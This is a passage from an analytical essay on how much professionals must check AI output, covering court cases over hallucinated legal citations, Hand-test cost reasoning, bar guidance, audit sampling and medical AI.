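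The leading English decision, the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), dealt with two cases together. In the first, Frederick Ayinde was suing a London council for interim housing. His barrister, Sarah Forey, who was still in training, drafted grounds that cited five nonexistent cases and misstated the Housing Act by describing a power to provide accommodation as a duty. One invented case carried the reference number of a real decision about a charity's business rates, so looking up the number would have exposed the error.

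Forey denied using AI. The court concluded that either she had included the fake cases deliberately or she had used AI and her denial was untrue. She said she lacked access to textbooks and subscription services. Here the court did reason from the cost of checking, giving her excuse little weight because she could have searched the National Archives' free website or gone to her Inn's law library.

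The law centre that instructed Forey did not normally check barristers' citations. The court referred the centre's solicitor to the regulator over how he had satisfied himself that she was competent, and over his response when the council wrote that the cases could not be found. He had approved a reply that treated the problem as a matter of citation errors. The referral over his response fits the cost-based rule well, because the chance that a barrister had cited five invented cases looked tiny before the letter but was high after it, and the check still took minutes.

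In the other case, Hamad Al-Haroun claimed £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank. He did his own legal research, partly with public AI tools, and his solicitor filed it without checking it. Of the 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist. Many of the other cases did not contain the words quoted from them or did not support the point they were cited for. One fake decision carried the name of Mrs Justice Dias, the judge who received the filing.

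At the $10 per lookup assumed earlier, checking that all 45 cases existed would have cost $450. Dias thought the only likely explanations for such a filing were a conscious attempt to mislead and an unacceptable failure to check. That inference works because checking was easy. If it had taken weeks, an honest and careful lawyer might also have missed the errors.

The High Court said that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before using them, and it did not refer to the cost of checking. It rejected a tax tribunal's suggestion that users reduce the risk by telling a tool not to answer when unsure or by asking it for the weaknesses of their case, and accepted only checks against an independent source.

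### Real cases with false contents

The errors in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026) took slightly more work to find. Heather Hersh, a lawyer in the case, filed a reply brief in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The brief contained 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements of law or fact. Most of the opinions it cited were real, so searching for their names would not have exposed the invented quotations.

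Fifteen of the quotations were attributed to nine opinions, all free online, and the other to the opponent's brief. Hersh could have opened each document and searched for the quoted words. Checking the misstatements would have taken some reading. She cited one case as reversing a sanctions award that it had affirmed, and she wrote that the other side had never served a formal motion, which her own file would have disproved.

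The judges did not weigh any of these costs. They asked Hersh whether and how she had verified the brief. She described no steps, and they concluded that she had taken none. She first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" and admitted using AI only when asked directly. The court fined her $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been candid. It added that ignorance of the risks was no longer an excuse. In 2024 the same court had considered requiring lawyers to certify that a person had checked any AI text, but it dropped the proposal because existing duties already covered this.

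In Britain, *AI at the tax tribunal*, published by the Scottish accountants' institute ICAS, describes a similar progression. In 2023, the appellant Felicity Harber relied on invented decisions, and in 2025 Bodrul Zzaman relied on genuine ones that did not help him. The First-tier Tribunal's *Gary Elden v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2026) dealt with inaccurate summaries of real cases.

Elden was contesting tax charges of about £211,000. He told the tribunal that he had relied fully on his accountants, a regulated firm, who prepared his skeleton argument, the outline filed before a hearing. According to the tax information site Ross Martin, the accountants at first would neither confirm nor deny using AI, but admitted it after seeing the draft judgment and blamed "acute time pressure". CMS's *First-Tier Tribunal (Tax Chamber) Appeal* (2026) reports that the tribunal called this use of AI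 "professionally incompetent" but let the appeal go ahead.

Checking a summary means reading the judgment, which accountants are likely to do more slowly than lawyers. The extra time does not help the firm much, because the firm chose which cases to cite and could have cited fewer.

### A rule that anyone could look up

The High Court's *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026) contains the clearest reasoning about the cost of a check. The case was a routine application to transfer an insolvency practitioner's cases to a replacement because he was changing firms. Judge Mullen asked the solicitors, Pinsent Masons, what power he had to release the outgoing practitioner from liability as a liquidator. They replied with a quotation from rule 12.37(5) of the Insolvency Rules that gave him that power.

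The judge was surprised because he knew that part of the rules. He looked up rule 12.37(5) on the government's free legislation website and found that it was about who may apply. A search of the rules for phrases from the quotation found none.

A junior solicitor, whom the judgment calls Lawyer A, had taken the text from an AI program the firm was piloting. The 59 pages of transcripts show that Lawyer A twice asked the program for the rule's exact words. Both times it produced the same invented text, with advice to verify the wording on the legislation website. A later reply added that this was worth "the few minutes" it would take. Lawyer A removed the quotation marks but left the invented rule in place, and sent the letter nine minutes after that reply.

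Two senior colleagues had approved the letter without knowing that AI was involved. The partner accepted the quotation as genuine. The other supervisor had once looked for such a power herself and found none, but she gave the letter only a cursory review because the partner had already approved it. If each reviewer relies on the one before, a second review catches few errors that the first missed.

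When the judge challenged the quotation, the firm described it in a second letter as a summary of several provisions. Lawyer A had drafted that explanation with the same program.

Judge Mullen called the failure to check "inexcusable", on the assumption that Lawyer A had not looked up the rule at all. He pointed out that a check would have prevented the error and shown that the program was unreliable. He also thought the court was especially exposed because the application had no opponent to catch a mistake. These are the three variables of the Hand test, though he did not use the formula. The burden of checking was a few minutes, the warnings indicated a higher chance of error, and the lack of an opponent made it more likely that an error would do harm.

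Other parts of the judgment read more like statements of a fixed duty. The judge said that pressure of work was no excuse and that lawyers could not outsource research or reasoning to AI. The facts did not require the judge to choose between the two approaches.

### Sanctions and claims for compensation

The judges in these cases decided whether to punish a lawyer for a false filing, not whether the lawyer was liable to a client for negligence, though lawyers sometimes cite the decisions as negligence rulings.

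| Proceeding | What the court must find | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 11 sanction (United States) | The signer did not make a reasonable inquiry first | A fine, or payment of the opponent's legal fees |
| Wasted costs order (England) | The lawyer acted improperly, unreasonably or negligently, this caused a party unnecessary costs, and an order is just | Payment to that party |
| Contempt of court (England) | The person knew the material was false, or had no honest belief that it was true | Up to two years in prison |
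| Negligence claim | Duty, breach, causation and damage | Compensation for the person harmed |

Contempt requires more than carelessness, so Al-Haroun's solicitor was not in contempt because he had not realised that the citations were false. The ease of checking can still be evidence of what someone believed. Judge Mullen doubted whether Lawyer A could have honestly believed the first letter after so many warnings, but he decided that contempt proceedings would be disproportionate and left the matter to the regulator.

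Wasted costs orders and Rule 11 sanctions come closer to negligence. In the Ayinde case, Mr Justice Ritchie ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each. He wrote that it would have been negligent to use AI without checking it, but he could not tell whether Forey had used it. The headline of Interlegal's article on *Cork v Smith*, *Court holds that failure to check AI is negligent*, overstates the decision, because Judge Mullen made no final findings of fact and was not deciding a negligence claim.

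None of these decisions awarded damages to a client. Gatehouse Law's *The Ghost in the Machine* (2026) expects a new kind of professional negligence claim to follow *Cork v Smith*, but the facts of the cases suggest why such claims may be slow to succeed. The council housed Ayinde before the hearing on costs. Elden's appeal survived. The Fifth Circuit overturned the order that Hersh's firm had appealed, despite her brief. In *Cork v Smith* the clients got the substance of their order, and Pinsent Masons agreed to pay the extra costs its letters had caused. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite the hallucinations because they were right on the merits.

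A client would have a stronger claim if the false citations themselves ended the case. In *Bandla v Solicitors Regulation Authority*, summarised in *Ayinde*, the High Court struck out an appeal that cited 25 non-existent cases. The appellant had written the grounds himself. If a solicitor had carelessly written them, the client would have lost the appeal because of the solicitor, but would still have had to show that the appeal had a real prospect of success.

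### People less able to check

If the duty depends on the cost of checking, courts should ask more of people who can check easily, and English courts and tribunals often do. In an appeal against a tax penalty, Harber cited nine invented decisions that she said had come from a friend in a solicitor's office. The tribunal accepted that she did not know how to find or check case law, the Law Gazette reported. She had never heard of the free websites that carry tribunal decisions.

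Bandla was also representing himself, but he had been a practising solicitor, and the judge counted this against him. The two outcomes also differ because Bandla kept the false citations after his opponent pointed them out. Still, the contrast suggests legal skill matters more than whether someone has a lawyer.

*Olsen v Finansiel Stabilitet* (2025) is weaker support than it may seem for basing the standard of care on the cost of checking. The appellants, who had no lawyer, were resisting a Danish judgment for about €5.8 million and relied on a summary of an invented Court of Appeal case. Mr Justice Kerr decided "narrowly and somewhat reluctantly" not to start contempt proceedings. His reason was that a court could probably not be sure they knew the summary was fake, not that checking was hard.

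Other judges have been less patient with people who have no lawyer. In *Ferris v. Amazon.com Services*, a Mississippi case cited by the Fifth Circuit, the court made a litigant without a lawyer pay the costs of answering his fabricated citations. In Britain, Marc Gunnarsson cited three invented tribunal decisions while resisting a demand to repay £12,918 in pandemic support. The judge criticised him and warned against relying on AI without checking, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI chatbot invented legal cases in taxpayer's failed appeal against HMRC*. The accountants' institute ICAEW (2025) has warned that future parties to tax cases may not be treated as leniently.

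How much time a lawyer had to check a brief can matter. In November 2026 a court spared a Delaware local counsel, a lawyer admitted where the court sits who often files papers written by lawyers elsewhere, a fine after the brief had arrived at the last minute. By contrast, a Kansas judge sanctioned several lawyers in a patent case for signing briefs with fabricated authority, as Bloomberg Law's *Patent Lawyers Sanctioned for AI-Made Errors in Overstock Suit* (2026) reports. A late brief makes a full check harder, but looking up a few citations takes minutes and may be enough to reveal the problem. Whoever wrote the brief also had longer to check it.

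### Who pays when the filer does not check

When an author doesn't check a citation, somebody else has to, and the check is harder by then. Haringey's solicitor searched for the five cases, failed to find them, and instructed a barrister to help. Forey, who had cited them, needed only to find each case or drop it, but the council had to satisfy itself that the cases did not exist. In a New York appeal described in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, the opposing lawyer found six invented cases in the opening brief. In the reply, the lawyer who had filed that brief acknowledged a serious error but cited more invented cases. The appeal papers contained 23 fake citations in all.

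Judges do the same work again. The Fifth Circuit reviewed online summaries of the cases in Hersh's brief to look for the source of her quotations, and wrote that it had put "tremendous effort" into the search. Judge Mullen had to write directions, hold a hearing and produce a judgment about two letters. In January 2026, New York judge Linda Kevins warned that such errors waste the opponent's and the court's money and may harm the reputations of judges whose names appear on bogus opinions.

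Courts have ordered repayment of some of these costs. In October 2026, a New York court awarded nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed false citations. In an insurance case in Massachusetts, a federal judge barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. But Hersh's $2,500 went to the court rather than to her opponents.

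The Hand test should count these costs as part of the loss even when the client loses nothing. The earlier example assumed that a false citation costs $5,000. If a false citation can cost an opponent $39,000, the test requires a $10 lookup that catches 99% of false citations once more than about one citation in 3,900 is false. That rate is well below the error rate of every chatbot that Liu and colleagues tested, and the calculation leaves out the judge's time.

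The prospect of paying such an order also gives a lawyer more reason to consider the full cost of her errors, although she pays only if somebody finds them. If opponents and judges together notice half of all false citations, and courts always shift the cost of those back to the lawyer, she expects to pay half of the loss she causes. She then has too little reason to check, even when the award in each detected case equals the loss.

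### Errors that rarely reach a judge

Almost all these decisions concern errors that were easy to find. An opponent can look up a citation without seeing the lawyer's file, and a judge can do it from the bench. But hardly anyone outside the firm can tell that a contract summary left out a clause or that a valuation was too low. Charlotin's list therefore consists mostly of cases where a check takes little effort and nearly always works.

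Even there, some errors go undetected. Belanger (2025), in *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, describes a Georgia court order that sided with a party who had apparently relied on invented cases. An appeals court vacated the order. Advocate's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* calls the invented case the easiest kind to catch. A real case cited for something it does not support will still turn up in a database search, and a quick skim may confirm that it deals with a related area of law. The Fifth Circuit likewise observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations and statements attributed to real cases. Some of the fall in Charlotin's numbers may therefore reflect a shift towards errors that courts are less likely to notice.

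This selection affects how much weight the judges' broad statements can bear. When the High Court wrote in *Ayinde* that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, it was dealing with 23 citations to cases that did not exist, five from Forey and 18 from Al-Haroun's side. The fixed-duty view and the cost-based view lead to the same result on those facts. A court might well use the same words if it had to decide whether a lawyer should have spent days looking for a precedent that her tool had missed, but the High Court did not decide that question in *Ayinde*.

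One passage in *Ayinde* suggests that lawyers' duties already treat omissions differently. The court lists solicitors' duties to make only properly arguable statements and to draw its attention to relevant cases "of which the lawyer is aware". A solicitor who leaves out a case she has never come across does not breach the second duty, although she may still have served her client incompetently.

A few decisions cover errors that take more work to check. In *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, sanctioned two Tennessee lawyers for more than 24 fake citations and for citing real cases that did not support their claims, according to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. When he learned that quotations in his filing did not exist, he deleted the quotation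 marks, which took seconds. He left his inaccurate account of the cases in place, though correcting it would have meant reading them. The court fined him $2,500 but did not penalize the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

Errors in expert reports can be hard for outsiders to find, because an expert's conclusions may depend on data and methods that the other side has to reconstruct. Statistics can also omit these cases. Stanford CIS (2025) sorted 114 American cases from Charlotin's list by law firm, but left out entries tagged as involving experts, including *Concord v. Anthropic*.

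The Court of Appeal in England dealt with a different problem in 2026, in a case of grievous bodily harm. A police officer had uploaded a transcript of interviews with the victim's mother to Microsoft's Copilot and asked for the "most tear-jerking" personal statement, to secure the highest sentence. Even if every fact in the result had matched the transcript, the statement would not have been the mother's own account. The judges said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way, and did not ask whether the officer had checked this one.

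## Professional rules on how much to check

After something has gone wrong, judges decide whether someone checked enough. Professional bodies and court administrators try to settle the question beforehand, and have issued a lot of guidance on AI since 2024. Following this guidance protects a lawyer only to the extent that courts let her profession define careful work.

### How far a profession sets its own standard

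John Bolam had electroconvulsive therapy for depression at Friern Hospital in London in 1954. The doctor gave him no muscle relaxant, and the convulsions fractured his pelvis. Some doctors at the time used relaxants, while others thought the drugs were more dangerous than the convulsions. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital, and English courts now apply the same test to other professions.

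In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords limited the test by holding that a judge may reject a body of professional opinion that does not withstand logical analysis, although it expected this to happen rarely. A two-year-old boy with breathing trouble had suffered brain damage after a doctor failed to come when a nurse called. The hospital argued that the doctor would not have put a tube in his windpipe even if she had come, and that this would have been a proper decision. The expert witnesses disagreed about whether it would have been proper, and the hospital won.

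One of the precedents they relied on, *Edward Wong Finance v Johnson Stokes & Master* (1984), involved solicitors in Hong Kong, who usually completed property sales by handing over the money in return for the other side's promise to deliver the title documents later. One solicitor took the money and disappeared. The Privy Council found the lender's solicitors negligent, even though nearly everyone there worked the same way, because the risk was obvious and easy to avoid. For the same reason, a custom of filing AI research without looking up the cases would not be a defence. Lawyers might be able to defend a custom of relying on an AI valuation that costs $1,000 to trace, since competent lawyers could give reasons for it.

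American courts give most defendants less protection for following custom. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) begins its account of custom with *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which tugs without working radio receivers missed reports of an approaching storm. Only some tugs carried radios at the time, but Learned Hand held the owners negligent because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Hurwitz and Lu describe custom as a floor of knowledge and not a ceiling on what the law can require.

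This reasoning usually doesn't apply to doctors and lawyers, because American courts judge them by customary care. The best-known exception is the Washington Supreme Court's *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling was 32 and had been seeing her eye doctors for years when one of them first tested her eye pressure and found that glaucoma had already destroyed much of her sight. Eye specialists did not routinely test people under 40, because only about one in 25,000 people in that age group has glaucoma. The court held the doctors liable anyway, since the test was simple, cheap and harmless.

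At odds of one in 25,000, a $5 test that never misses is worth giving if preventing the loss of sight is worth more than $125,000, which seems plausible. But that calculation leaves out the cost of following up people with high eye pressure who would never go blind, which the court did not count. Few American courts have followed *Helling*, and the year after the decision Washington's legislature passed a law meant to restore the professional standard.

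The risk that justifies looking up citations is much higher than the risk that justified the eye test in *Helling*. The most accurate chatbot that Liu and colleagues tested invented about one citation in 80, which is some 300 times the risk of glaucoma. The loss is usually far smaller than blindness, but the lookup is still well worth the effort. A court that followed *Helling* would require it even if most lawyers had stopped doing it.

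### The American Bar Association's opinion

The American Bar Association, whose ethics opinions guide lawyers but do not bind them, told lawyers in Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024) to understand the capabilities and limits of any AI tool they use. In a passage Williams quotes, it wrote that the right amount of checking "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task". Past experience with a tool can give a lawyer "a reasonable basis for relying on its results" and so allow her to check less.

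The opinion gives the example of a lawyer with many long contracts to summarise. She first tests the tool on a smaller set by reading those contracts and comparing them with the summaries. If the summaries are accurate, she does not necessarily have to read the rest. Mississippi's bar later copied the passage on past experience word for word in its own opinion and added the motto "trust but verify".

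The National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) objects that vendors keep changing their models, interfaces and safeguards, so experience with a tool last week may not predict how reliable it is today. The American Bar Association calls the technology "a rapidly moving target" and cites a study by Magesh and colleagues that found frequent errors in legal research tools. The article would allow testing on a subset of documents only for limited triage or a first pass. A lawyer who relies on a tool's summaries should have tested that tool recently on the same kind of documents, and should test more when the stakes are higher.

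The critics are right about citations. With the earlier figures, a $10 lookup is worthwhile if at least about one citation in 500 is false. To be 95% confident that the rate is lower than that, a lawyer would have to look up about 1,500 citations without finding a false one. A lawyer who says that her tool has never invented a case has probably not checked that many. If she relied on its citations without looking them up, her experience is not evidence that they were real.

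The bar association's approach works better for routine contract summaries, where 27 audited summaries without an error are enough to justify relying on the rest. But the opinion does not specify how many contracts to test, and a small test can pass a bad tool. A tool that gets one summary in five wrong has a 33% chance of passing a test on five contracts. Requiring a perfect result can also rule out a good tool. A tool that is wrong 3% of the time is good enough for this work, yet it would produce 27 correct summaries in a row only 44% of the time. A firm that finds an error or two should enlarge the sample before it gives up on the tool.

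A tool that tested well may do worse after it changes. Liu and colleagues found that the share of invented citations was more than five times as high for GPT-5.1 as for the best version of GPT-4o. If an update raised the error rate in contract summaries by the same proportion, it would go from 3% to 16%. Relying on an unchecked summary would then cost $320 in expected losses, while checking it would cost $246, so checking would become the careful choice.

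The remedy is to test again, which costs less per summary on a larger job. In the earlier example, a sample of 27 added $36 to the cost of each of 300 summaries. If the developer changes the model once during the job, a second sample brings the total to $132 per summary, still less than the $168 it costs to check every one. A third sample would bring the total to $168, so the firm may as well check them all. On a job of 3,000 contracts, each new sample adds less than $4 per summary, so the firm could afford to test after every update.

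A sample also gives little information about the most important contract. With the same figures, a contract should be checked if a mistake in it would cost more than about $7,100. A careful lawyer would therefore check those contracts individually and rely on the sample for the rest. The opinion's example does not make this distinction, and the National Law Review is right that it should.

But the article goes too far in the other direction. Under its approach, lawyers would treat as unverified any output that may affect legal advice, court filings, factual statements or clients' rights, which describes nearly everything a lawyer produces. For the routine summaries, this would mean paying for checks that cost more than the errors they prevent. The article then ends by telling lawyers to verify "according to risk", which is much the same principle that the bar association adopted. The remaining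 dispute is over how good the evidence has to be before a lawyer treats a risk as low, and on that the critics have the stronger argument.

### Auditors and surveyors

Auditors faced a similar problem long before AI, because they cannot examine every transaction in a large company's books. They test some transactions and draw conclusions about the rest. International Standard on Auditing 530, which auditors follow in many countries, sets out how. The auditor decides what rate of error she can tolerate and takes a sample large enough to make a misleading result acceptably unlikely. She gives every item in the population a chance of being selected. When she tests amounts, she also projects the errors she finds onto the whole population.

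The standard sets the method but leaves the tolerable error rate to the auditor's judgment, and that rate determines the sample size. To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of items are wrong, she needs to check 59 items and find no errors. For fewer than 1%, she needs to check 299, also without an error. If the bar association had used this method in its contract example, it would have answered the complaints about risk and unrepresentative samples, but not the complaint about changing tools. An AI tool may change while someone is sampling its output, unlike a company's books for last year.

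Surveyors' valuations are harder to judge because they have no agreed right answer. English courts therefore allow a margin around the figure a competent valuer would have reached. In *K/S Lincoln v CB Richard Ellis Hotels* (2010), the judge suggested 5% either way for an ordinary house, 10% for a one-off property and 15% for one with exceptional features. A claim normally fails if the valuation is inside the margin. If it is outside, the court then considers whether the surveyor was careless.

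The margin of error allowed for valuations lets a court judge a valuation without deciding how much checking it needed. A surveyor who adopts an AI's figure that turns out to be 4% too high for an ordinary house is safe from liability even if she did no checking. The margin also makes a tool's error rate measurable, as the share of its valuations that fall outside the margin. A lawyer valuing a lawsuit has no such margin, because there are far fewer comparable settlements than comparable houses.

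### New York's review rule

New York's courts apply the same duties to every filing, whether or not AI helped to write it. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) added Part 161 to the court rules, effective 1 June 2026, for civil and criminal cases. It permits lawyers and parties to use AI in papers they submit. Because the duties are the same either way, they should not have to disclose that use.

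The duty to check appears in a model rule that individual judges may adopt. It requires anyone who uses AI to prepare a paper to "carefully review" it and personally make sure that it contains no invented cases, statutes or other material. Their signature certifies that they did the review and that the paper contains nothing invented, and the court may impose sanctions if either is untrue. The New York Unified Court System's notice to lawyers, *The New York State Unified Court System Has Adopted a New Rule* (2026), describes this duty without mentioning that judges can choose whether to adopt the rule. The judge's choice makes little practical difference for invented cases, because a signature already certifies that a paper contains no false material statement of fact and no frivolous argument.

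The model rule requires the signer to guarantee that a filing contains no invented material, however much effort the check takes. This is reasonable because the check takes little effort and the signer can always delete a case she cannot find. The rule also requires careful review but does not define it. A lawyer could read a brief closely, confirm every citation, certify the review honestly and still miss the one decision that binds the court. The rule does not specify how long she should have looked for it.

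State legislators have proposed a different fixed rule. According to the New York State Bar Association's *Is This AI Rule Necessary?*, Assembly Bill 8546 would require an affidavit disclosing AI use in court filings. Disclosure might prompt a judge or an opponent to look harder, but it doesn't oblige the author to check anything. It also becomes less informative as more people use AI, because if almost every filing carried the affidavit, it wouldn't help anyone identify the filings that need attention.

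Williams read all the AI rules and guidance that apply in the New York courts and found that they repeatedly call for evidence that does not exist. Trainers tell lawyers to ask vendors whether a tool has "a known error rate". Guidance for legal aid organisations advises them to measure error rates themselves. A state bar committee conceded that independent benchmarks were unavailable but still told lawyers to vet their tools for reliability and accuracy. In Williams's account, institutions that cannot find the evidence require a process instead, such as a written policy, a training course, a pilot, a checklist or a human review.

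The courts' interim policy for their own staff declares general-purpose AI tools unsuitable for legal writing and research because they may produce false citations and analysis. Lawyers, however, may use the same tools for the same work if they review the result. The courts' technology division also approves products for staff, but its approval certifies only that a product is technologically safe, not that it performs a particular task well.

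Pilot projects produce some evidence, but Williams points out that most firms neither record the results properly nor share them, so every firm starts from nothing. The exception is the software that sorts documents in large lawsuits, because computer scientists and lawyers spent years working out together how to test it, which no single office could have done with a pilot.

Williams's best example of process failing is *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), a federal case in Mississippi. The law firm had a written policy that required lawyers to verify AI output independently, but one of its lawyers still filed documents with hallucinations, and the court sent the lawyer on a training course. Williams stresses that the policy didn't specify how much verification was required.

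That explanation fits the harder checks better than it fits this case. A lawyer doesn't need an error rate to know that she should look up the cases she cites, and a more precise policy would probably not have helped someone who ignored a simple one. Missing evidence matters when checking takes so long that a lawyer has to choose which parts of a long draft to check. A duty of careful review then requires her to work hard but gives no guidance on which parts to choose.

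### When to fix the amount of checking in advance

The legal economist Louis Kaplow gave the classic account of the choice between rules and standards in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, and courts give a standard its content afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at excessive speed is a standard. Somebody has to work out what speed is safe in either case. Lawmakers do this once for a rule, but under a standard drivers have to predict what a court would think, and each court that hears a case has to decide.

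A rule therefore takes more work to write and less to use. The extra work is worthwhile when the same situation recurs often. When situations are rare or differ widely, a lawmaker would waste effort on cases that never arise, and it takes less work to let courts judge the ones that do.

A fixed rule suits citations because lawyers file enormous numbers of them and the same lookup settles nearly every one. The regulator doesn't need to know the exact error rate, because measured rates are far above the level that justifies a lookup. The rule could simply require lawyers to open every authority they cite. That is clearer than requiring careful review, and it would also catch the invented quotations that a search for case names misses. The rule will remain justified until tools become several times more accurate, and even then following it would cost a few dollars per citation.

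Valuing a lawsuit calls for a standard rather than a fixed rule, because few valuations are alike and whether a lawyer may rely on an AI tool depends on how well she would do the work herself. A fixed rule would either ban the tool where it is better than she is or permit it where it is worse.

Contract summaries fall in between. They are numerous and similar, which favours a rule, but the right amount of checking depends on the error rate and the stakes, which vary by tool and client. If a regulator set a number this year, it would probably be wrong next year. The regulator could instead set the method, as the auditing standard does, by requiring firms to test a random sample, repeat the test when the tool changes, check the most valuable contracts individually and keep the results. The New York City Bar kept its 2024 advice general because the tools change quickly. That advice will last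 longer, but it leaves each lawyer to work out alone how much to check.

Another reason to regulate in advance is that lawsuits do not reach every harm. Hurwitz and Lu describe regulation as prescribing conduct beforehand and tort law as evaluating it afterwards. Shavell's 1984 article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, argued that regulation has the advantage when the people who cause harm could not pay for it or would escape suit. Omissions in legal work often escape suit because a client seldom learns that her lawyer missed a precedent. They are also the errors that regulators know least about how to catch. At this stage, requiring firms to measure and report what their tools leave out would be more useful than requiring a fixed number of hours of review.

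A professional rule does not settle what a court will decide. Hurwitz and Lu surveyed reported American cases about injuries involving technology and found that complying with an industry or technical standard is almost never conclusive, and that breaking one is rarely enough by itself to prove negligence. They expect courts to treat AI standards the same way, especially because organisations are writing them unusually early, before there is much experience of accidents. Legal Futures similarly concludes from *Bolitho* that in England, following guidance does not protect a defendant if the guidance fails logical scrutiny. So a lawyer who tests a tool on five contracts and cites Opinion 512 in her defence could still lose.

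### Negligent use and negligent failure to use

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement of July 2026 applies this English approach to AI. It does not bind any court, but Mills & Reeve expects it to influence judges (*FutureProof*, 2026). Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) quotes the taskforce's view that reasonable care is "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific". A court will hear expert evidence on how a competent professional would have done the task and will take account of any guidance from regulators. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) gives the example of surveyors, whose professional body, the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors, has published guidance on AI that is likely to shape how courts judge them.

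Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* reports that the Taskforce expects professionals who use AI to investigate a system before using it for clients, especially if it is new or comes from an untested provider, and to make sure that somebody has tested it enough for the task. They should also be able to explain to clients, at least in broad terms, how it works. A professional who fails to oversee the system's outputs is likely to be negligent. Hughes-Williams and Brain (2026), in *Legal statement on liability for AI harms*, describe the Taskforce's example of a barrister who leaves invented authorities in written submissions.

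Both sides of the dispute over checking can find support in these rules. Oversight of outputs could mean reading every one, as the fixed-duty view requires, or testing a sample and watching for signs of trouble. The emphasis on the task and the situation favours the second reading for routine work. So does the demand for testing, which would matter less if a professional had to check every output anyway. The barrister's case is no help in choosing between the two readings, because the check in that case takes little effort.

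Sir Geoffrey Vos, the senior judge who chairs the Taskforce, has long urged lawyers to check AI output and to keep an audit trail proving they checked it. This record matters more under a standard than under a rule. A judge later reviewing a contract summary cannot tell from it how carefully the lawyer tested the tool, so she needs the sample, the results and the date.

The Taskforce also thinks that a professional can be negligent for not using AI if a reasonable professional of comparable rank and specialism would have used it in that context. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* lists two examples from the statement besides that of a radiologist. An auditor may be negligent for not using AI to look for fraud in a business with too many similar transactions for people to practically review each one. A solicitor may be negligent for not advising a client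 to consider an AI-assisted tool to review large volumes of documents.

The auditor has a strong case for using software to flag payments, because its false alarms cost little to check and she would almost certainly have missed the frauds it misses if she had worked by hand. Suppose a company makes a million payments a year and 100 are fraudulent. If she examines 200 at random, she has about a 2% chance of seeing even one of the frauds. If software flags 500 payments, 50 of them fraudulent, and it costs $20 to look at the paperwork behind each, she can check them all for $10,000 and is almost certain to find that something is wrong.

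She can therefore benefit from the tool without knowing its error rate, as long as she keeps doing the tests she would have done without it. But if the tool flags nothing, she may feel reassured and drop those tests. Its omissions would then do harm, and she would need to know how often it misses a fraud.

The solicitor's example is more modest, since the duty is only to raise the option with the client. It also falls in the one area of legal work where lawyers have long measured how much their software misses. In *Gormsen v Meta Platforms* (2025), the Competition Appeal Tribunal did not require any particular tool and left the method to the supervising solicitor, according to Legal Futures. It held that AI-assisted review is not necessarily experimental when it supplements human review with quality control. It also accepted that better technology can change what counts as a reasonable and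 proportionate search. A solicitor who still has junior lawyers review a million documents may soon have to justify the cost.

Outside such cases the duty is doubtful. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* asks whether professionals should be left to choose between suitable tools, and reads the radiologist example as suggesting liability only where the tool could make a major difference to the result. Hughes-Williams and Brain note that the profession has taken up AI unevenly, and that resources and support differ widely. Under *Bolam*, this uneven uptake protects those who work without AI, because a responsible body of their colleagues still does the same.

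That protection depends on having reasons, and a professional may have good ones, such as confidentiality, a client's instructions, cost, or a lack of evidence that the tool is reliable. Legal Futures advises professionals to decide on their reasons at the time, because a general objection to AI put together after a claim arrives will carry little weight. In a case like *Gormsen*, where the tools have a track record and working by hand costs far more, a professional who says "we have always done it this way" is making nearly the same argument as the Hong Kong solicitors.

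Custom can also change quickly once lawsuits begin to affect it. Wilhelm Röntgen demonstrated the medical use of X-rays in 1895, but many doctors at first saw them as an interesting toy. Hurwitz and Lu recount that American courts were admitting X-ray pictures in malpractice cases by 1897, before most doctors had accepted them. Surgeons were soon advised to take X-rays in every obscure or difficult case, if only to protect themselves.

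## Medicine and outputs a clinician cannot check

A surgeon can see a fracture on an X-ray, but some AI tools read scans by detecting patterns that no doctor can see, so a doctor cannot check their results by looking at the scan again. These tools are the hardest case for the proposal that the care a user owes should depend on what a check costs and how well it works.

Other medical outputs are no harder to check than a contract summary. If a tool drafts a discharge summary from a patient's record, the doctor can compare the drugs, diagnoses and test results in the draft with the record. She can also find omissions, because the record is fixed. If the comparison costs $10 of her time and catches 80% of errors, and an uncaught error does $5,000 of harm, she should make it when more than one draft in 400 contains an error. These figures are illustrative, but a tool would have to be very accurate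 before she could sign its drafts unread. A note drafted from a conversation is harder to check a week later, when only a recording could show what the patient said.

A radiologist has no source to check against when a tool flags a mammogram that looks normal to her. A second look takes only about a minute, but she still won't see the pattern the tool detected. The Hand test does not require that second look because it would catch almost no errors.

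### An infinite burden

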